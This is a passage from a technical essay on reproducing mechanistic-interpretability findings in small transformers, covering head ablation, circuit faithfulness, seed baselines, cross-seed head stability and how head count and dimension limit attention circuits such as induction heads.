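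But the damage from removing a head also depends on the other heads. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may have almost no effect, even though removing both causes severe damage. A retrained model with two induction heads where the original had one could therefore seem to fail an ablation standard that it would pass if the reproducer removed both heads together. The result also depends on whether the remaining heads are allowed to adapt. Wen and colleagues compare two older studies that differed on this point. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled one head at a time and left the others unchanged, the most important heads tended not to be interpretable. Voita and colleagues let the model keep training while they pruned it, and most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions.

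The reproducer must also choose what will replace the removed head's output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset, and resampling uses its output on a different text. All three can give later layers inputs they would never normally receive.

### Testing a whole circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by keeping it and replacing the signals from everything outside it, the reverse of a head ablation. They then measure how closely the output still follows the full model's, which they call faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one.

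The study used 14 tasks. Researchers had already worked out circuits by hand for four of them. Three of these are tasks in GPT-2 small: choosing which name completes a sentence, giving a later year and forming an acronym. The fourth is completing Python documentation in a four-layer attention-only model. The other ten tasks came from InterpBench, a set of small transformers built to carry out known computations. For each circuit, the team made alternatives by swapping some of its components for components outside it, using 30 seeds for each number of swaps. It also ran four automatic circuit-finding methods with 30 seeds each. The seeds varied the swaps and the searches, but the team didn't retrain any models, so the study can't show whether a circuit would reappear in a retrained one.

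The team judged each circuit by how often it gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts while resampled signals replaced everything outside the circuit. For the year task, the team counted correct answers instead. A misranking occurs when the circuit that ranks higher on faithfulness does worse on this test. The table shows the results for pairs of rival circuits made by swapping. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts.

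| Models | Replacement | Pairs misranked | Median loss in answers matched | Misranked pairs losing 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | resampling | 5.7% | 1.0 point | 12% |
| Language models | mean | 15.5% | 3.0 points | 38% |
| Language models | zero | 32.1% | 14.1 points | 65% |
| InterpBench | resampling | 3.1% | 0.5 points | 24% |
| InterpBench | mean | 6.0% | 1.5 points | 36% |
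| InterpBench | zero | 33.2% | 13.7 points | 70% |

A damaged circuit sometimes scored higher on faithfulness than the known mechanism. On one InterpBench task with zero replacement, this happened in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, and the damaged circuits' rate of matching answers was 61 points lower on average. Faithfulness also misranked circuits found by the automatic methods. For the language models, it misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of each method's pairs under resampling. Two other ways of scoring faithfulness had the same problem.

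The resampling figures are less alarming than the rest. With 100 test prompts, a one-point loss is a single prompt, so chance may explain some of these reversals. The mean and zero figures partly reflect disagreement between kinds of replacement, because the behavioural test always used resampling. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses. They have therefore shown that selecting circuits by faithfulness can favour the one that behaves worse, a narrower finding than the failure to recover mechanisms that their title suggests. The gap is smallest in InterpBench, where the known mechanisms matched at least 97 per cent of answers.

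The team's explanation is that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the circuit's inputs. To test this, it took 100 misranked pairs and made up to 50 attempts per pair to reverse the wrong preference by restoring the full model's signals on some of the replaced connections. In 96 pairs, at least one attempt succeeded and also held on new prompts. A suitable restoration therefore usually exists, but a typical one might not work. Still, the search succeeded in 60 pairs at the smallest level of restoration, which often involved the inputs to just one component.

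Removing one head should distort the model less than removing everything except a circuit, because most of the model keeps its normal inputs, so the study gives little reason to abandon single-head ablations in small models. It does give good reason to distrust a faithfulness score as proof that two circuits are the same. Even the reference circuit can be a weak standard. The published circuit for the documentation task, the only one in an attention-only model, matched 34 per cent of the full model's answers under resampling, and one automatic method averaged 37 per cent.

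To claim that two models have the same circuit, a reproducer needs to test the links between its parts. For induction, they could remove the previous-token head's contribution from the keys of the induction head, changing nothing else. If the circuit is the usual one, the induction head should then stop attending to its target. A head that finds its target through copied positions, as some in GPT-2 seem to, may pass every earlier test but fail this one.

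### Writing the standard down

The reproducer should aim for the same level of claim as the original paper. Failing to find a circuit doesn't count against a paper that shows only an attention pattern and describes it as typical, but a similar attention pattern isn't enough to reproduce a claim that two heads form a circuit. The written standard should name the measure, the test data, the threshold, the number of seeds and the rule for choosing which head to compare with the original, since heads have no fixed order across models. If the standard uses ablation, it should also specify what replaces the ablated activations.

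For an induction head, the statement might read, "In at least eight of ten seeds, some second-layer head will have a prefix-matching score above 0.5 on random blocks of 20 to 50 tokens. Replacing the outputs of all such heads with their means will raise the loss on the second copy by at least half as much as in the original model." These numbers are examples, and suitable ones depend on the original result and on how much models differ when only the seed changes.

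The statement should also distinguish a failed reproduction from a run that did not test the claim. If a model never reaches the original's accuracy, that run has not tested the claim about the heads, and the reproducer should report how many seeds ended this way. If enough models reach that accuracy but fewer than eight contain the head, the reproduction has failed. If the heads appear but removing them does too little damage, the reproducer should report that the head-level score matched and the ablation claim failed, even if the attention patterns look exactly like the published ones.

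## Measuring how much the random seed changes by itself

Suppose the original paper reports an induction head with a prefix-matching score of 0.82, but the best head in the retrained model scores only 0.61. The reproducer may have guessed the wrong embedding size, but models with identical settings also differ if they start from different random weights or see their data in a different order. The seed baseline is how much a measurement differs between such models. Without it, the reproducer can't tell whether a gap of 0.21 is large or small.

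To find the baseline, the reproducer trains the same model several times with different seeds. If five seeds score 0.58, 0.61, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.87, the published 0.82 is within their range. If they score 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63, the seed probably doesn't explain the difference from 0.82, and the reproducer should look for a wrong setting or a difference in the analysis. If the scores vary widely, matching the published result is also less informative, because a model with the wrong settings might have matched it too.

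A simple summary of the spread is the standard deviation, which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, used to study ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. For a published value x, and n retrained models with mean m and standard deviation s, the seed is an unlikely explanation when

|x − m| > t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here t is Student's t, a multiplier that is larger when s comes from fewer models. The 1 under the root accounts for the published model being a single draw, and the 1/n accounts for uncertainty in m. At the 5 per cent level, t times the root is 4.97 for three seeds, 3.04 for five, 2.37 for ten and 2.14 for twenty, so going from three seeds to ten helps much more than going from ten to twenty. The published score could lie up to 0.38 from the mean in the first example above, and up to 0.05 in the second.

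This rule assumes that the scores cluster around one value, which is false if only half the seeds form the head. A cruder check that avoids this assumption is whether the published model's score falls outside the range of the n retrained models' scores. If the published model is another draw from the same settings, this happens with probability 2/(n + 1), or 18 per cent for ten seeds. Both checks will raise more false alarms if the original authors trained several models and published the clearest one.

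### From several seeds to a baseline

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix every setting, including the guesses, and train five to ten models that differ only in their seed.
2. Count and set aside any models that never learned the task.
3. In each model, find the head that corresponds to the published one.
4. Compute the chosen measure on the same test data for every model, and record each value as well as the mean and standard deviation.
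5. Repeat the analysis on one model with fresh test data, to see how much of the spread comes from the analysis.

The first step is easy to get wrong because a seed can control several things. Ten runs that keep the default seed in Hugging Face's Trainer train on their examples in the same order, even if their initial weights differ, so the spread in their results leaves out the effect of data order. The software used to train the Pythia models shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed changes the order and also produces sequences that no other run contains.

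Heads need matching because their numbering is arbitrary. Swapping head 2 with head 5, along with all their weights, leaves the model's predictions unchanged. If the head has a known function, the reproducer can run the test for that function on every head and choose the one that scores highest. Otherwise, they can look for the head with the most similar attention pattern.

The last step is to guard against variation in the circuit search itself, which is separate from variation in training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran an automatic circuit search three times on the same Pythia models, under five input conditions. In the 70-million-parameter model, 87 per cent of the connections specific to one condition appeared in only one of the three searches. Among connections shared by all five conditions, 82 per cent appeared in all three. Someone who searched each of two retrained models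 only once could therefore mistake variation in the search for a difference between the models' circuits.

### Comparing heads by where they read

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 models to measure how closely attention heads recur. They used 24 configurations of smaller models, covering every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), feed-forward layers (with or without) and two optimisers. Each configuration had 50 retrained models. Two further configurations copied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, with five models each. The smaller models had an embedding size of 512 and trained on 2 billion tokens from C4, a web-text dataset. The GPT-2 copies trained on 9 billion tokens from OpenWebText.

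The team compared attention patterns because their rows and columns stand for token positions, which mean the same thing in every model with the same tokenizer. For head i in one model, called the anchor, and head j in the same layer of another model, it flattened both patterns into long vectors and took the cosine of the angle between them:

c(i, j) = Σ A_i(r, k) A_j(r, k) / (‖A_i‖ ‖A_j‖)

The sum runs over every reading position r and every position k it can see, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Identical patterns give 1, and patterns that never put weight in the same place give 0. The stability of head i is then

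S(i) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ max_j c̄(i, j)

where c̄ is the cosine averaged over 100 prompts, the maximum picks the best match in the other model's layer, and the sum runs over the other N − 1 models. Averaging over prompts before choosing the match is sensible, since a head has to resemble the anchor across the whole set and can't win on one lucky sentence.

In 8-layer models with 8 heads per layer, feed-forward layers and the Adam optimiser, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through. When the team let a head match heads in any layer of the other model, most heads still matched best with one at the same depth, although middle-layer heads often matched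 best with one in a neighbouring layer.

Bali and colleagues calculated these stability figures by comparing one anchor model per configuration with the others, so a set of 50 models gave 49 comparisons out of a possible 1,225. A reproducer with ten seeds can compare all 45 pairs, which avoids relying on a single anchor that may be unusual.

The team also removed heads one at a time, replacing their outputs with zeros, and compared the damage with each head's stability. The correlations within layers were small and noisy, but they became more negative with depth, so in later layers the less stable heads tended to matter more. This would make circuits in deep models harder to reproduce, but each correlation is based on only 8 to 16 heads, so I wouldn't rely on it.

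### What a cosine of 0.70 is worth

It would be natural to read 0.70 as "70 per cent the same", but the score of two unrelated heads can be far above zero if both rest on the first token. Take a row in which two heads each put 0.8 on the first token and the remaining 0.2 on different tokens. Their cosine is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94

Both heads put their unused attention on the first token, but they attend differently to the other tokens. The models' published configuration keeps the TransformerLens default of adding a start token, which gives heads a place to put unused attention. Removing the first column and rescaling each row would bring the score in this example down to 0. Multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector, as Elhage and colleagues did in their drawings, would also reduce the problem.

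Taking the best of many candidates raises the score further, even when none is a real counterpart. If the cosines between unrelated heads average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 8 independent candidates would average 0.64, and the best of 16 would average 0.68. Bali and colleagues recognise this effect when they allow matches from any layer. It may also help explain why the gap between stable and unstable layers was somewhat smaller with 16 heads than with 8. The method also allows two heads in the anchor to match the same head in the other model, so the score may stay high even if that model has only one head where the anchor has two.

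Some of the fall from 1.0 to 0.70 between layers could also reflect how varied the heads are within each layer. The team found that heads within an early or late layer resembled each other, whereas middle-layer heads were more distinct. If all eight heads in a layer look alike, any of them matches any other well, and the layer will score close to 1 no matter how the seeds differ. Anyone reproducing the result can check this by computing the same best-match score between different heads of one model and reporting it next to the score between seeds.

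Prompt length also affects the measure. Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew. They attribute this to greater variability in how tokens interact, which may be part of the reason. But short prompts also force some agreement, because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few have few tokens to attend to. For a head that always reads the previous token and one that spreads its attention evenly, the cosine similarity between the attention patterns is 0.68 on a 5-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt, although neither head has changed its behaviour. Stability scores are therefore comparable only between prompts of the same length.

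The first-token effect and the choice of the best match both raise the scores, so they don't explain away the instability. Middle-layer heads may recur even less faithfully than 0.70 suggests. But 0.70 can't be used as a ready-made seed baseline for another model, because Bali and colleagues didn't run a full sweep of training settings and kept several fixed, including the learning-rate schedule and warm-up.

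### Weight decay and the optimiser

The team deliberately varied only one training choice, the optimiser (Adam or AdamW). Switching to AdamW clearly raised head stability in all the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward layers, but only slightly in shallower models with feed-forward layers. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, hardly changed. Two groups could therefore train equally good models, but one could find it much harder to find the same heads again in a second training run.

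AdamW is Adam with a separate weight-decay step, and the two make the same updates when weight decay is zero. The published training files use a weight decay of 0.1 for AdamW and none for Adam, so the comparison is between decay and no decay. A paper that reports only "we used AdamW" omits the weight decay value, which matters here because libraries have different defaults. For GPT-2 small, the files also list a learning rate of 0.00005 for Adam and 0.0001 for AdamW, so differences between those two models can't be attributed to the optimiser alone.

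Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlations between query weight size and stability range from −0.22 to −0.96 in their 4-layer models and from −0.03 to −0.84 in their 8-layer ones. The 2-layer correlations are all exactly 1 or −1 because each is computed from only two points, so they don't show how strong the relationship is. The team also confirmed that AdamW kept the heads' outputs smaller.

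Smaller weights might give higher stability for two reasons. Weight decay may steer different seeds towards the same solution, or it may only flatten the attention patterns, because smaller queries and keys produce smaller scores, which softmax turns into more even weights. For example, if two heads choose among four tokens with scores (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), the cosine similarity of their attention patterns is 0.29. Halving the scores raises it to 0.72, even though the heads still prefer different tokens. To help separate the two explanations, one could compare the rise in similarity for matched heads with the rise for deliberately mismatched ones, and check which token each head attends to most.

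The residual stream looked steadier than the heads in every configuration, whichever optimiser the team used. The team compared streams using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models have the same pattern of similarities between their internal vectors across prompts. Rotations don't affect CKA, so two streams can score 1 even if they store the same information in different directions. The cosine similarity used for attention patterns doesn't adjust for such differences. A CKA of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.7 are therefore on different scales, and the gap between them is weaker evidence of a steadier stream than it appears. It is still plausible that different sets of heads together produce similar information in the stream, since all the models have to make similar predictions from it.

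### Similar timing and similar jobs

Results from the Pythia models are more reassuring, mostly because researchers asked different questions about them. Van der Wal and colleagues trained models with ten seeds at each size, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found that accuracy and the linguistic information in the models' internal vectors changed in nearly the same way during training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports a comparable result for four seeds of one small language model. The large-scale structure was very similar across seeds, but the details differed for reasons the paper does not identify.

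Models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa to measure how far models with different seeds gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and it settled at about 0.5. With four equally common answers, that means two models agree on 62.5 per cent of the questions. Loss and average accuracy are therefore poor guides to how much the seed alone changes anything more specific.

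Two of the 50 runs, both of 410-million-parameter models, had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually poor accuracy. Someone who trained a model of that size once would have had a one-in-five chance of getting such a run. Statistics of the weights became abnormal well before performance suffered, but the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably, so early stopping would not have saved much training. The team identified outliers as runs more than two standard deviations from the mean. That rule cannot flag any run when there are only five seeds, because no value in a set of five can lie more than 1.79 standard deviations from the set's mean.

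Trott used nine of the seeds at each of four model sizes to study previous-token heads, which form the first half of the usual induction circuit. He measured the average attention each head gave to the preceding token in a collection of English stories, and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model through training. These heads appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Their attention curves over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 between sizes.

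Any two curves that stay flat, rise once at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly, so a correlation of 0.99 does not show that the curves are nearly identical. The checkpoints near the rise are also about a factor of two apart, so the head could form hundreds of steps later in one seed than in another without much effect on the correlation. The result shows that timing is consistent on the scale of the whole training run, but not that the head forms at the same step in every seed. Trott measured only where heads attended and did not test whether the models used them.

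Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did test which components a model uses, but across checkpoints and model sizes rather than seeds. One of their tasks gives a model "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and checks whether it rates "Mary" as more likely than "John". In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, a head in layer 4 began copying the right name after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. When heads stopped performing a function in this way, other heads began performing it. The team measured how much each step of the circuit mattered by blocking the signals between groups of heads, and the results stayed fairly steady throughout training. The larger models mostly relied on the same steps, but they also used a type of head that the 160-million-parameter circuit lacked.

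If a head can stop performing a function partway through training, a reproduction inspected after a different amount of training than the original may use different heads for that function, even if the two models share every setting and the seed.

### Different positions and different wiring

Models trained with different seeds can differ in where a component sits and what it connects to. In Trott's smallest models, the main previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, found differences in the circuit. He trained three transformers with the same recipe on a retrieval task, a longer version of induction. Given the pairs "c d", "b c" and "a b", then the query "a", the model has to follow the chain and output b, c and d. Each model had 12 layers with one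 head per layer, and all three solved the task with an error below 0.01.

Muşat worked out each circuit from the attention maps, then checked it by replacing every head's attention with an idealised version. Useful heads put all their attention on the expected target, while unused heads attended uniformly or only to the current token. The error stayed below 0.05, so the circuits account for most of what the models do. In all three models, the first useful head linked the two tokens of each pair, much as a previous-token head does in induction, but the rest of the circuit was very different. Each model used four heads, although three would have been enough.

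A model can solve the task in several ways. It can follow the links in order from the query, or it can first join "b c" to "c d" and then jump along the combined link. Even if every model used the same chain of four heads, there would be 495 ways to place it in 12 layers. With only three models, the experiment can show that circuits differ but can't estimate how often. Models with this much spare capacity may also vary more than smaller ones.

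These findings fit with the Pythia results because training constrains some properties of a model more tightly than others. Trott distinguishes five ways two components can correspond: in function, position, when they develop, how they relate to other components, and arrangement in weight or activation space. Function and timing should recur across seeds because the loss rewards copying the right token and the training data largely determine how soon that is worth learning. But a previous-token head in layer 3 can be just as useful as one in layer 4, since the residual stream carries its output to every later layer. Small differences in the initial weights may therefore determine which layer the head forms in.

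The directions in which a model stores information may also vary with the seed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues from a two-layer transformer and a small Pythia model that models trained with different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation. If so, measurements of activity should agree once the researcher has rotated one model to line up with the other, but a direct comparison of weights will make the models look unrelated. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two models of computer code had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but processed them at different depths and built them up differently. Those two models differed in more than their seed, so their initial weights may not be the cause.

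A two-layer attention-only model allows only one arrangement of the usual induction circuit across its layers, compared with 66 in a twelve-layer model. This fits Redwood's report that the pair of heads formed reliably in two-layer models, and the widening gap that Bali and colleagues found in deeper ones. Someone reproducing a result in a two-layer model can reasonably require the induction head to be in the second layer.

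Muşat's experiments also include a difference that the seed can't plausibly explain. Models trained to output the whole chain learned to follow it link by link, and deeper ones got further along chains of five links. He also trained 64 models, eight at each depth from one to eight layers, to output only the last token, and all of them failed, even on chains of three links. Someone reproducing the work who guessed the wrong training target could have tried many seeds without finding a circuit to compare.

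## Setting the embedding size and the number of heads

With a seed baseline in hand, the reproducer can start testing guesses about the missing settings. The embedding size and the number of heads belong together, because most transformers divide the first by the second to get the head dimension. A head with dimension d computes its scores for a whole text as

S = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d

where each row of X is the stream vector at one position. W_Q and W_K have d columns each, so the rank of S is at most d. However long the text is, every row of scores is a mixture of the same d rows. The table shows the options for one attention layer with embedding size 64, leaving out biases.

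| Heads | Head dimension (highest rank of S) | Attention patterns | Weights in each head | Weights in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 2,048 | 16,384 |

The cap also applies to copying, because W_V and W_O pass everything a head copies through d dimensions. In the eight-head model, a previous-token head can write only eight numbers about the preceding token, and the induction head has to identify the token from those.

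The embedding size also limits how much information each position can hold. For induction over the 26 letters of the alphabet, the residual stream has to carry both the current letter and the previous one. Giving every letter its own direction in both roles takes 52 dimensions, which leaves 12 for positional information when the embedding size is 64. With an embedding size of 32, the directions have to overlap, so a query for one letter also partly matches others.

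### What a small head can attend to

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proved that a head can produce any pattern of positive weights over n tokens if its dimension is at least n and the token vectors are linearly independent. If its dimension is smaller than n, there are some patterns it can't produce. By that standard, the heads of the eight-head model in the table can't produce every pattern for texts longer than eight tokens.

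The theorem doesn't identify the lost patterns, though, and the proof's example is a one-dimensional head reading two tokens, one of them a zero vector. Attending to the previous token needs only two dimensions. Place L positions evenly around a circle and let the key at position j be

k(j) = (cos(2πj/L), sin(2πj/L))

W_Q then turns each query back by one step, so that q(i) = k(i − 1). The dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, which gives

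q(i) · k(j) = cos(2π(i − 1 − j)/L)

The score is 1 at the previous token. The next-best positions, one step to either side of it, score cos(2π/L), so the gap is

g = 1 − cos(2π/L) ≈ 2π²/L²

The gap g is 0.076 for L = 16 and 0.0012 for L = 128. To attend sharply, the head has to multiply its scores by some factor β, so that each neighbour gets e^(−βg) times the weight of the target, which is the previous token. If βg = 3, each neighbour gets 0.05 times as much, and the target gets about 1/(1 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.91 of the attention. That requires β = 3/g, or about 39 for L = 16 and 2,500 for L = 128. Because the attention formula divides by √2, W_Q and W_K together have to supply factors of about 56 and 3,500. If both matrices stretch their inputs by the same factor and the position vectors have length one, that factor must be 7.5 for L = 16 and 59 for L = 128.

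A head with a separate direction for every position would need a factor of only 5 to 7 at these lengths. Training usually starts from small weights, and weight decay keeps them small, so a two-dimensional head may never reach the factor it needs. If the factor reached only 39 at L = 128, the last position would give 12 per cent of its attention to the previous token and most of the rest to nearby positions. On a heat map, the thin diagonal line would become a wide, blurred band.

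The difficulty shrinks quickly as the head dimension grows. With four dimensions, a head can use a second circle, which the 128 positions go around 11 times. Neighbouring positions are close together on the first circle but far apart on the second, so the factor falls from 2,500 to about 24. A head dimension of 8 should therefore be enough for a previous-token head, if training finds a suitable arrangement.

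*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) reports a similar blurring in trained models with rotary position encoding, which gives each head several circles that turn at different speeds. Going from one head to four at a fixed width left each head with fewer circles, and peak attention on sequences of 48 tokens fell from 0.69 to 0.30.

A head needs more dimensions to compare the contents of arbitrary vectors than to find a fixed position. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) notes that a low-rank head cannot compute the plain dot product of two stream vectors. Its transformers failed at regression from examples in the prompt unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) proves that one full-rank head can approximate a search for the nearest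 vector to any accuracy, while a layer with heads of low rank r may need a number of heads that grows at least as fast as (d/r)^(1/ε) to keep the relative squared error at ε with d-dimensional inputs. Induction over a small vocabulary is easier, because the head only has to tell a fixed list of tokens apart.

### More heads or larger ones

Guessing fewer heads is not necessarily safer. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) shows, for the family of constructions it considers, that when a layer has to pick out many more targets than the embedding has dimensions, dividing the targets among several heads can take less total key dimension than giving them all to one. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' own measurements on BERT-large, a 24-layer language model with embedding size 1,024, show only a small drop in performance from using more heads. The question-answering score was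 90.89 with 8 heads and 90.45 with 32, even though the head dimension fell from 128 to 32.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that adding heads of dimension 4, 8 or 16 improved learning on two synthetic tasks. It hypothesizes that each head has a separate chance of learning the right pattern, so more heads make it more likely that one will. On one of the tasks, larger heads also lowered the training loss when the number of heads stayed the same. But the embedding size grew with every added head, so the improvement from adding heads can't be attributed to their number alone.

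The head dimension in the original model may not be the embedding size divided by the number of heads. Bhojanapalli and colleagues propose setting it independently, and with this change their models with embedding size 512 matched BERT-large. In such a model, the parameter count depends on the number of heads.

### One layer with two heads, or two layers with one

Adhikari's small symbolic models show what a second head adds. The model reads a start token, two different names, one of those names again and a marker, and must then give the name that appeared only once. The vocabulary has six names and two special tokens, and the embedding size is 8. A one-layer model with a single head of dimension 8 gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent. A one-layer model with two heads of dimension 4 solved the task perfectly, so the second head mattered more than the lower rank of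 each head.

Adhikari's explanation is that one head can't both detect the right name and copy it. The arithmetic supports something close to this. In a single layer, the marker's query can't depend on which name came back, and a head applies the same W_V and W_O to every name it reads. If the head raises the logits of those names, the repeated name does at least as well as the other unless the head happens to favour the right position. If it lowers them, the four absent names come out ahead. Two heads can combine a sum with a difference. Adhikari found that the output of the first head lay closest to the sum of the two name vectors, and that of the second closest to their difference:

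(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

Adhikari describes the second head in this model's published attention maps as attending to the repeated name and to whichever of the first two names differs from it. But in a one-layer model, the marker's scores for the first two positions can't depend on the third, so for any given pair of names, the ratio between their attention weights must be the same whichever name is repeated. The pattern can therefore hold only as an average over many names, and someone who checks a single prompt may not find it.

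A two-layer model with one head per layer, each of dimension 8, performed about as well but used a different method. Subtracting the first layer's output from the second layer's queries reduced accuracy by nearly 100 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the values and 27 per cent for the keys. Yet the marker's attention in the two layers looked much like its attention in the two heads of the one-layer model, so someone comparing only those rows could conclude that both models use the same circuit.

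Both results describe performance on the training data, because every batch contained all 60 possible sequences. The training description also omits the number of steps and seeds, so anyone reproducing the work has to find out how often the two-head solution appears.

### What extra width cannot replace

A larger embedding can't always make up for a missing head. Take a one-layer attention-only model that reads two bits and has to report whether they differ. With one head, the difference between the logits for "same" and "different" is a fraction s/z. The denominator z comes from softmax and is always positive, so the sign of s decides the answer. Since the head only adds up contributions from separate positions, s(x₁, x₂) is a constant plus one term for each bit. It follows that

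s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

Correct answers require both terms on the left side of the equality to be zero or more and both terms on the right to be negative, which is impossible at any embedding size. With two heads, putting the two fractions over a common denominator produces products that involve both bits, so the equality no longer has to hold. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) credits Viswanathan with a solution in which one head roughly computes AND and the other OR.

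*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) generalised this argument. In the paper's one-layer model, k heads can compute whether k bits contain an odd number of ones, but they cannot do this for k + 1 bits, even with unlimited width and numerical precision. The argument also gives a minimum number of heads for following chains of several matches, but that minimum is one for ordinary induction, so it doesn't rule out any number of heads there.

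Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a bound for ordinary induction. A one-layer transformer can perform it on every sequence of n tokens only if

h × m × p ≥ c × n

where h is the number of heads, m the embedding size, p the number of bits of precision and c a constant. Two layers can manage with a fixed h and m, and a p that grows only with the logarithm of n.

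In the proof, Alice has k bits and Bob wants the bit at position i, which only he knows. If only Alice can send a message, it must contain at least k bits, because she doesn't know which one Bob wants. Together they fill in a sequence of 2k + 1 tokens. Alice's bits take every second place, and Bob puts a question mark before bit i, a zero before each of the others, and a question mark at the end. A model that performs induction will output bit i at the end. Each head takes a weighted average, so Alice's tokens affect its output only through their own average value vector and their total weight. Alice can send Bob just those numbers, about h × m × p bits in all, and he can work out the model's output. So h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to k.

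The argument fails if the model has a second layer, because Alice's tokens can attend to Bob's in the first layer. The previous-token head does this when it copies the question mark onto the bit that follows it.

At the sequence lengths common in small experiments, the bound excludes very little. One head with 64 dimensions and 32-bit numbers provides 2,048 bits, and a sequence of 257 tokens requires only about 128. The theorem also allows the one-layer model to use arbitrary functions to encode tokens and decode the result, which real models can't do. The theorem therefore probably doesn't explain why Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in small one-layer models. If a retrained one-layer model has no induction head, the reproducer should still reconsider the number of layers before trying a larger embedding.

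### Iteration heads and the embedding size

In a two-layer model, the embedding size can change which circuit forms. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers with two layers, one head per layer and feed-forward layers to work through a list step by step. In one task, the model reads numbers x₁ to x_L and an end marker, then writes running results, each calculated as

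s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (modulo 11)

To write s_t, it has to find x_t. The team's proposed circuit does this in three steps.

1. At each output position, the first head attends to the end marker and picks up the marker's position.
2. The first feed-forward layer subtracts that position from the current one to work out t.
3. The second head attends to position t and reads x_t.

Cabannes and colleagues call this an iteration head. They saw the expected patterns in models with an embedding size of 128 trained on simpler tasks. Replacing the attention patterns with ideal ones left accuracy perfect, and removing either head's attention to its target reduced performance to near chance.

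The team then varied the embedding size and the maximum sequence length. With small embeddings, the first head could still find the end marker, but the second had trouble finding x_t, and accuracy fell. Cabannes and colleagues attribute this to the subtraction, which works in few dimensions only if the position vectors form a special geometric arrangement that their models struggled to learn. The circle shows that a two-dimensional head can attend to the previous token, but training may still fail to find such an arrangement.

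Some models learned a solution that avoided the subtraction. The first head copied the previous input into each position, so each position held two inputs and the second head only had to attend to every other position. Someone reproducing the result who expected a smooth diagonal would see gaps and might conclude that the mechanism was missing.

The experiment is a limited guide to choosing an embedding size. With one head per layer, the embedding size is also the head dimension, so either could have caused the change. The team trained only one model for each combination of embedding size and length, and the results varied noticeably between neighbouring combinations. They also counted only attention weights above 0.5, so a head that attended to the right position but spread its attention too widely would have scored as absent. When tracking whether a sum is odd or even, one-layer models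 learned to write correct steps with a completely different circuit.

### Several induction heads in one layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model with embedding size 64 and eight heads per layer, the same values as in the last row of the table above. The model saw two images, each followed by a label, then a third image from one of the two classes, and had to give its label. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour, and the strongest, Head 3, formed first.

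Removing Head 3 lowered accuracy by only about 1 per cent, and removing any other single second-layer head made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then removed every second-layer head except one. The model reached 98 per cent accuracy with only Head 3 and 75 per cent with only Head 2, where guessing between the two labels would give 50 per cent. The other heads must therefore have made up for the loss of Head 3 in the first test, which is why removing one head at a time makes the model seem hardly to need induction heads.

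The links between the layers overlapped too. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. One of them fed into three of the induction heads, and another fed into two. A search for the textbook circuit, with one previous-token head connected to one induction head, would miss most of these links. Singh and colleagues also tried to find the links by multiplying weight matrices, as Elhage and colleagues had done. This method identified the main links, but its results were much noisier than those from ablation.

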